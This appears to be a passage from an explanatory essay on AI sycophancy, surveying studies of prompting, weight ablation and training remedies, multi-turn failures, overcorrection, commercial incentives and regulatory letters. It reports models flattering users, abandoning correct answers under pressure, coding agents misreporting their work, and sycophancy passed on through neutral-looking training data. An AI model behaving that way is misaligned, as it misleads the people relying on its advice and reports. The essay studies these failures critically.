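To test the result, the researchers gave newer models real conversations in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic. The newer models continued these conversations as if the earlier replies were their own. This is a hard test because models tend to stay consistent with their earlier replies. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationships, and it also improved in other areas of personal guidance.

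So about half of the problem remained in these difficult conversations. Anthropic says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training, because many other things changed between the two models. A Claude model also graded the responses, and it may share some of the faults it was checking for.

### Removing a thousand numbers

Researchers can also change a finished model without retraining it. Vennemeyer and colleagues did this by adding or subtracting patterns of internal activity. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, looked for the weights that contributed most to giving in to a user's false claim, then set 1,000 of them (about one in ten million of the model's weights) to zero in each of two small open models.

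The models gave in less often afterwards, including on new questions and when users applied pressure in ways the researchers hadn't used to choose the weights. They did about as well as before at reading, recalling facts and writing code. But they also became less willing to accept a correction from an expert, a textbook or a software tool, even when the correction was right.

To see why, the researchers searched again for important weights, this time using only examples in which a model followed a reliable source. About a third of the 1,000 weights they found were the same as before. A model seems to use some of the same weights to give in to a mistaken user and to follow a reliable source, so it is hard to remove one behavior without damaging the other.

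The method also didn't consistently reduce excessive praise for users' work or excessive validation of their moral views. This fits Vennemeyer and colleagues' finding that praise and false agreement are separate.

### "Don't be sycophantic"

The easiest remedy is to give the assistant an instruction. In *Ask Don't Tell* (2026), Dubois, Ududec and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, compared several such instructions. They took 40 debatable questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, and rewrote each as a statement, a belief and a firm conviction. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered, and two AI graders scored the answers for sycophancy from 0 to 15.

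Three methods reduced sycophancy. The first was an instruction to respond "without being sycophantic". The second was an instruction to turn the user's statement into a question before answering it. In the third, one model rewrote the statement as a question and another model saw only that question. Both kinds of rewriting worked better than the direct instruction.

The researchers reported their results on a statistical scale on which a difference of *d* multiplies the odds of a high score by exp(*d*). Without a remedy, the models stood at 1.13. With the direct instruction they stood at 0.51, so the odds of a high score changed by a factor of

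exp(0.51 − 1.13) ≈ 0.54

If half of the ordinary answers scored above some level, about 35% would still score above it after the instruction. The figure would be about 27% if the same model rewrote the statement before answering, and about 16% if a separate model rewrote it. The separate model probably helped because the answering model never received the user's belief.

Instructions can also backfire in weaker models. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that adding "Be critical" to users' messages raised the share of replies that took a clear position on harmful plans from 16% to 51%. But prompts like this often led their small model to write replies that didn't engage with the request, for example by criticizing its grammar.

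### How to ask

The owner can reword her messages herself, without waiting for a developer to do it. In the experiment by Dubois and colleagues, answers showed almost no sycophancy when users asked plain questions, much more when they made statements, and more still when they said they believed the claim or were convinced of it. "Should a bakery with these accounts open four shops in a year?" is therefore a better message than "I'm convinced we should open four shops."

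Phrasing the request as a question isn't enough by itself, since Parikh found that a stated preference or a hesitant "maybe?" also draws agreement. It is safest to leave out the preference, or to ask about the plan as if someone else had written it. That is easy with a cat's name but much harder with a plan that its author has spent months on, and an assistant that remembers earlier conversations may still have a record of her opinion.

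Warning people that an assistant flatters them seems less effective. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which warning labels changed what people thought of a sycophantic assistant but didn't reliably reduce its influence on how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends.

### The fifth reply

Most of these results concern the first reply to a single message, but much of the sycophancy comes later in a conversation. *FIGS* (2026) tests assistants in conversations with five user messages, using an AI judge to quote the sentence that most clearly shows each failure. Of the sycophantic sentences it quoted, 6% came from the assistant's first reply and 31% from its fifth, compared with 20% each if they had been spread evenly. Only 1% of the most severe failures were in the first reply.

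Dubois and colleagues tested only single messages and warn that their results may not hold in longer conversations. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also scored replies to single prompts. Anthropic's stress test is the best evidence here that an improvement can persist in conversations that have already gone wrong, but it examined only the new model's next reply, not whether the improvement lasted for another ten messages.

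Vennemeyer and colleagues changed a model's internal activity to make it more sycophantic, rather than less, in conversations of up to five turns. The model gave in about a quarter of a turn sooner. This effect is small compared with the technique's effect on simple sums, which suggests that methods that work well on tidy examples may be weaker in real conversations. Researchers have recently built harder tests, such as *SPINE* (2026), in which the pressure lasts for up to 25 turns and each challenge responds to the model's last reply. Passing such a test would be much stronger evidence that a remedy works.

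### Models that stop listening

An assistant that never changes its answers avoids sycophancy but isn't much use as an adviser. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured how often models gave up a correct answer when a user merely objected, and how often they corrected a wrong answer after seeing evidence. They then trained four small open models to keep their answers under pressure.

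On one set of fact-checking questions, Llama 3.1 gave up its correct answers 32.9 percentage points less often after training. But it also corrected its wrong answers 53.7 points less often after seeing a reference note with the evidence. Before training, it answered about 63 in 100 of these questions correctly. If users objected to all 63 correct answers and showed it evidence on the other 37, the training would preserve about 21 correct answers and prevent about 20 corrections. Its accuracy before any pushback also fell by 7 points, so the training would probably have made it less accurate overall.

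Training on both behaviours together worked much better in this case. The model gave up correct answers 26.4 points less often and accepted evidence slightly more often than before. But the combined training failed to improve both behaviours on one of four question sets for Llama 3.1 and on three of four for Qwen3, the model that had been hardest to pressure before training. When the researchers trained Qwen3 only to stand firm, it gave in more often on all four sets.

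Commercial models show a similar pattern. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad gave models a claim that conflicted with their answer to a factual question. In half of the cases, the model's answer was wrong and the claim was right. When the claim came from the user, Claude Opus 5 adopted it 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time. When the same claims came from a source that the researchers described as trustworthy, Opus 5 adopted them only 27% of the time and Sonnet 5 98% of the time. The owner wants an assistant that resists her guesses and accepts her bank statement, and neither model comes close to doing both.

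System prompts that told models not to defer to users had the same drawback. The more a prompt reduced agreement with the user, the more it tended to reduce agreement with reliable sources.

Many tests would give a perfect score to a model that contradicts everybody, because every user in them is wrong. If half the users were right, that model would be correct half the time, the same as a model that agreed with everybody. A useful test needs both kinds of user and should count unfair criticism as well as unearned approval.

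A test can also miss sycophancy because of how its prompts are worded. In Parikh's study, one GPT-5.6 model agreed 28 points less often when the user added "right?" but 48 points more often when she said she had settled on her choice. A test that used only the first wording would make the model appear to have stopped flattering. A model could also learn to make a token objection in every reply, and a user who noticed this would soon skip the objections.

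Assistants can also overcorrect by becoming cold. Someone whose mother has just died may want comfort and have no false belief that needs correcting. But it is difficult to change a model's warmth without affecting its accuracy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which training models to be warm also made them more sycophantic. Developers who reverse that training may also make the models less kind.

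### Does flattery pay?

A company that makes its assistant less flattering may lose customers. People in Cheng and colleagues' experiments trusted the agreeable chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. Batista and Griffiths describe earlier research in which people also rated sycophantic models as less biased. If users mistake agreement for fairness, a developer can't count on them to choose the fairer assistant.

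The harm from flattery is also easy to miss. The owner enjoys the compliment today, but if her fourth shop fails in a year, she may blame the landlord or the weather. A company that compares two models over a fortnight will see which one people liked, but the comparison will end before the shop closes. OpenAI's trial of its April 2025 update had this weakness. Customers were later angry when the company replaced GPT-4o with a less flattering model.

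Conlon and Schwardmann found some evidence that the market limits flattery. They asked people whether they wanted to use the same chatbot for a later decision, and the answers affected whether they did. People who had talked to the extra-sycophantic version were somewhat less willing to use it again, though the evidence for this was weak. The researchers also sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies. On average, these models were about as sycophantic as the experiment's ordinary chatbot, and newer ones were no more sycophantic than older ones.

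So companies don't seem to be competing to flatter people more. But this comparison used only opening replies, where *FIGS* found the fewest failures. Conlon and Schwardmann also suggest that existing models may already give people about as much validation as they want. In that case, a company would have reason to avoid adding flattery but no reason to remove the flattery its models already give.

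Reputation gives companies a stronger reason to act, at least when the flattery is obvious. OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update within days of public ridicule. OpenAI and Anthropic now present lower sycophancy as an improvement when they release a model, though they choose which tests to publish.

Business customers ought to value candour because false good news harms their business, and software developers do complain when coding agents misreport what they have done. This is only indirect evidence that candour helps sell an assistant. The executive who chooses an assistant for a whole company may like being agreed with as much as anyone else, and the employees who have to fix the problems it causes may have no say in the choice.

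### Letters from attorneys general

Officials have started to treat sycophancy as a consumer protection problem. In December 2025, attorneys general from dozens of American states and territories wrote to OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Anthropic and other AI companies about sycophantic and delusional outputs. They asked for safety tests before release, independent audits and a way to report incidents. The letter created no new legal duties, but companies can't safely ignore it because state attorneys general can sue under consumer protection law.

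Three months earlier, the US Federal Trade Commission had ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, to explain how they tested companion chatbots for harm. It also asked how they made money from users' engagement, the incentive that worries critics of flattering assistants. The inquiry was mainly about children and teenagers, not business advice.

The lawsuits over deaths and breakdowns add a financial risk. Even if a company wins, its lawyers may have to explain internal messages about why it released a model despite employees' doubts. But this pressure is strongest where someone has been badly hurt. Nobody is likely to sue because an assistant praised a mediocre marketing plan, so companies could make their models much safer for people in crisis without reducing everyday flattery.

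Legal pressure could also encourage overcorrection. A company that expects regulators to ask for a sycophancy score has a reason to lower it in the easiest way available. If the required test includes only mistaken users, the company could do that by training a model to object to everyone. Regulators would do better to ask also for results with users who are right, and from conversations long enough to reveal failures that come after the first reply.

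### Faster to fix, faster to undo

A developer can correct an assistant much faster than an executive can change a company. OpenAI took about a day to restore the earlier GPT-4o for hundreds of millions of people. Training surgical teams to speak up at American veterans' hospitals took two months of preparation and a year of coaching at each site. An executive also has to win over each layer of managers, while a developer can give every copy of a model the same update.

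The results are also easier to check, because researchers can ask the old and new models the same questions. Parikh's test costs about a dollar per model.

Some remedies that help people have no obvious equivalent for a model. An anonymous channel can protect an employee from a vengeful boss. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad tried something similar by telling models that only an independent grader, not the user, would see the answer. The models followed the user's false claim about as often as before, possibly because they weren't reacting to the audience.

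A correction can last longer in a model than in an employee because the model's weights don't drift. A business that keeps using the same version with the same instructions should keep getting much the same behaviour, while a finance manager may return to old habits after one bad meeting. But developers replace their models every few months and retire the old ones, and each replacement goes through its own training. In April 2025, an ordinary OpenAI update introduced a fault over two days.

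Sycophancy can also return through the training data. Developers often use existing models to write the responses that a new model learns from. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the new model could become much more sycophantic when a more sycophantic model wrote the preferred responses and a less sycophantic one wrote the rejected ones. The responses looked neutral, so an engineer who read them might find nothing to remove.

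Assistants also differ from organizations in who can change their behaviour. A good manager can make one team more candid without permission from head office, and each company can try its own approach. A few AI developers set the default behaviour for most users of assistants, so one developer's decision can help or harm a great many people at once. Organizations with enough expertise can retrain an open model themselves, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues have released their data and code, but most small businesses, such as bakeries, will use whatever the developer releases next.

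The owner can at least check whether an update has changed how the assistant judges plans. She could save an old plan with a flaw she now understands, such as loan repayments that start too early, along with a sound plan for comparison. After each update, she could paste both into several new conversations, with memory turned off and no hint of what she thinks. If the assistant no longer mentions the repayments, or starts finding serious faults in the sound plan, she should trust its advice less. She couldn't repeat this test on her finance manager, who would recognise the plans the second time.
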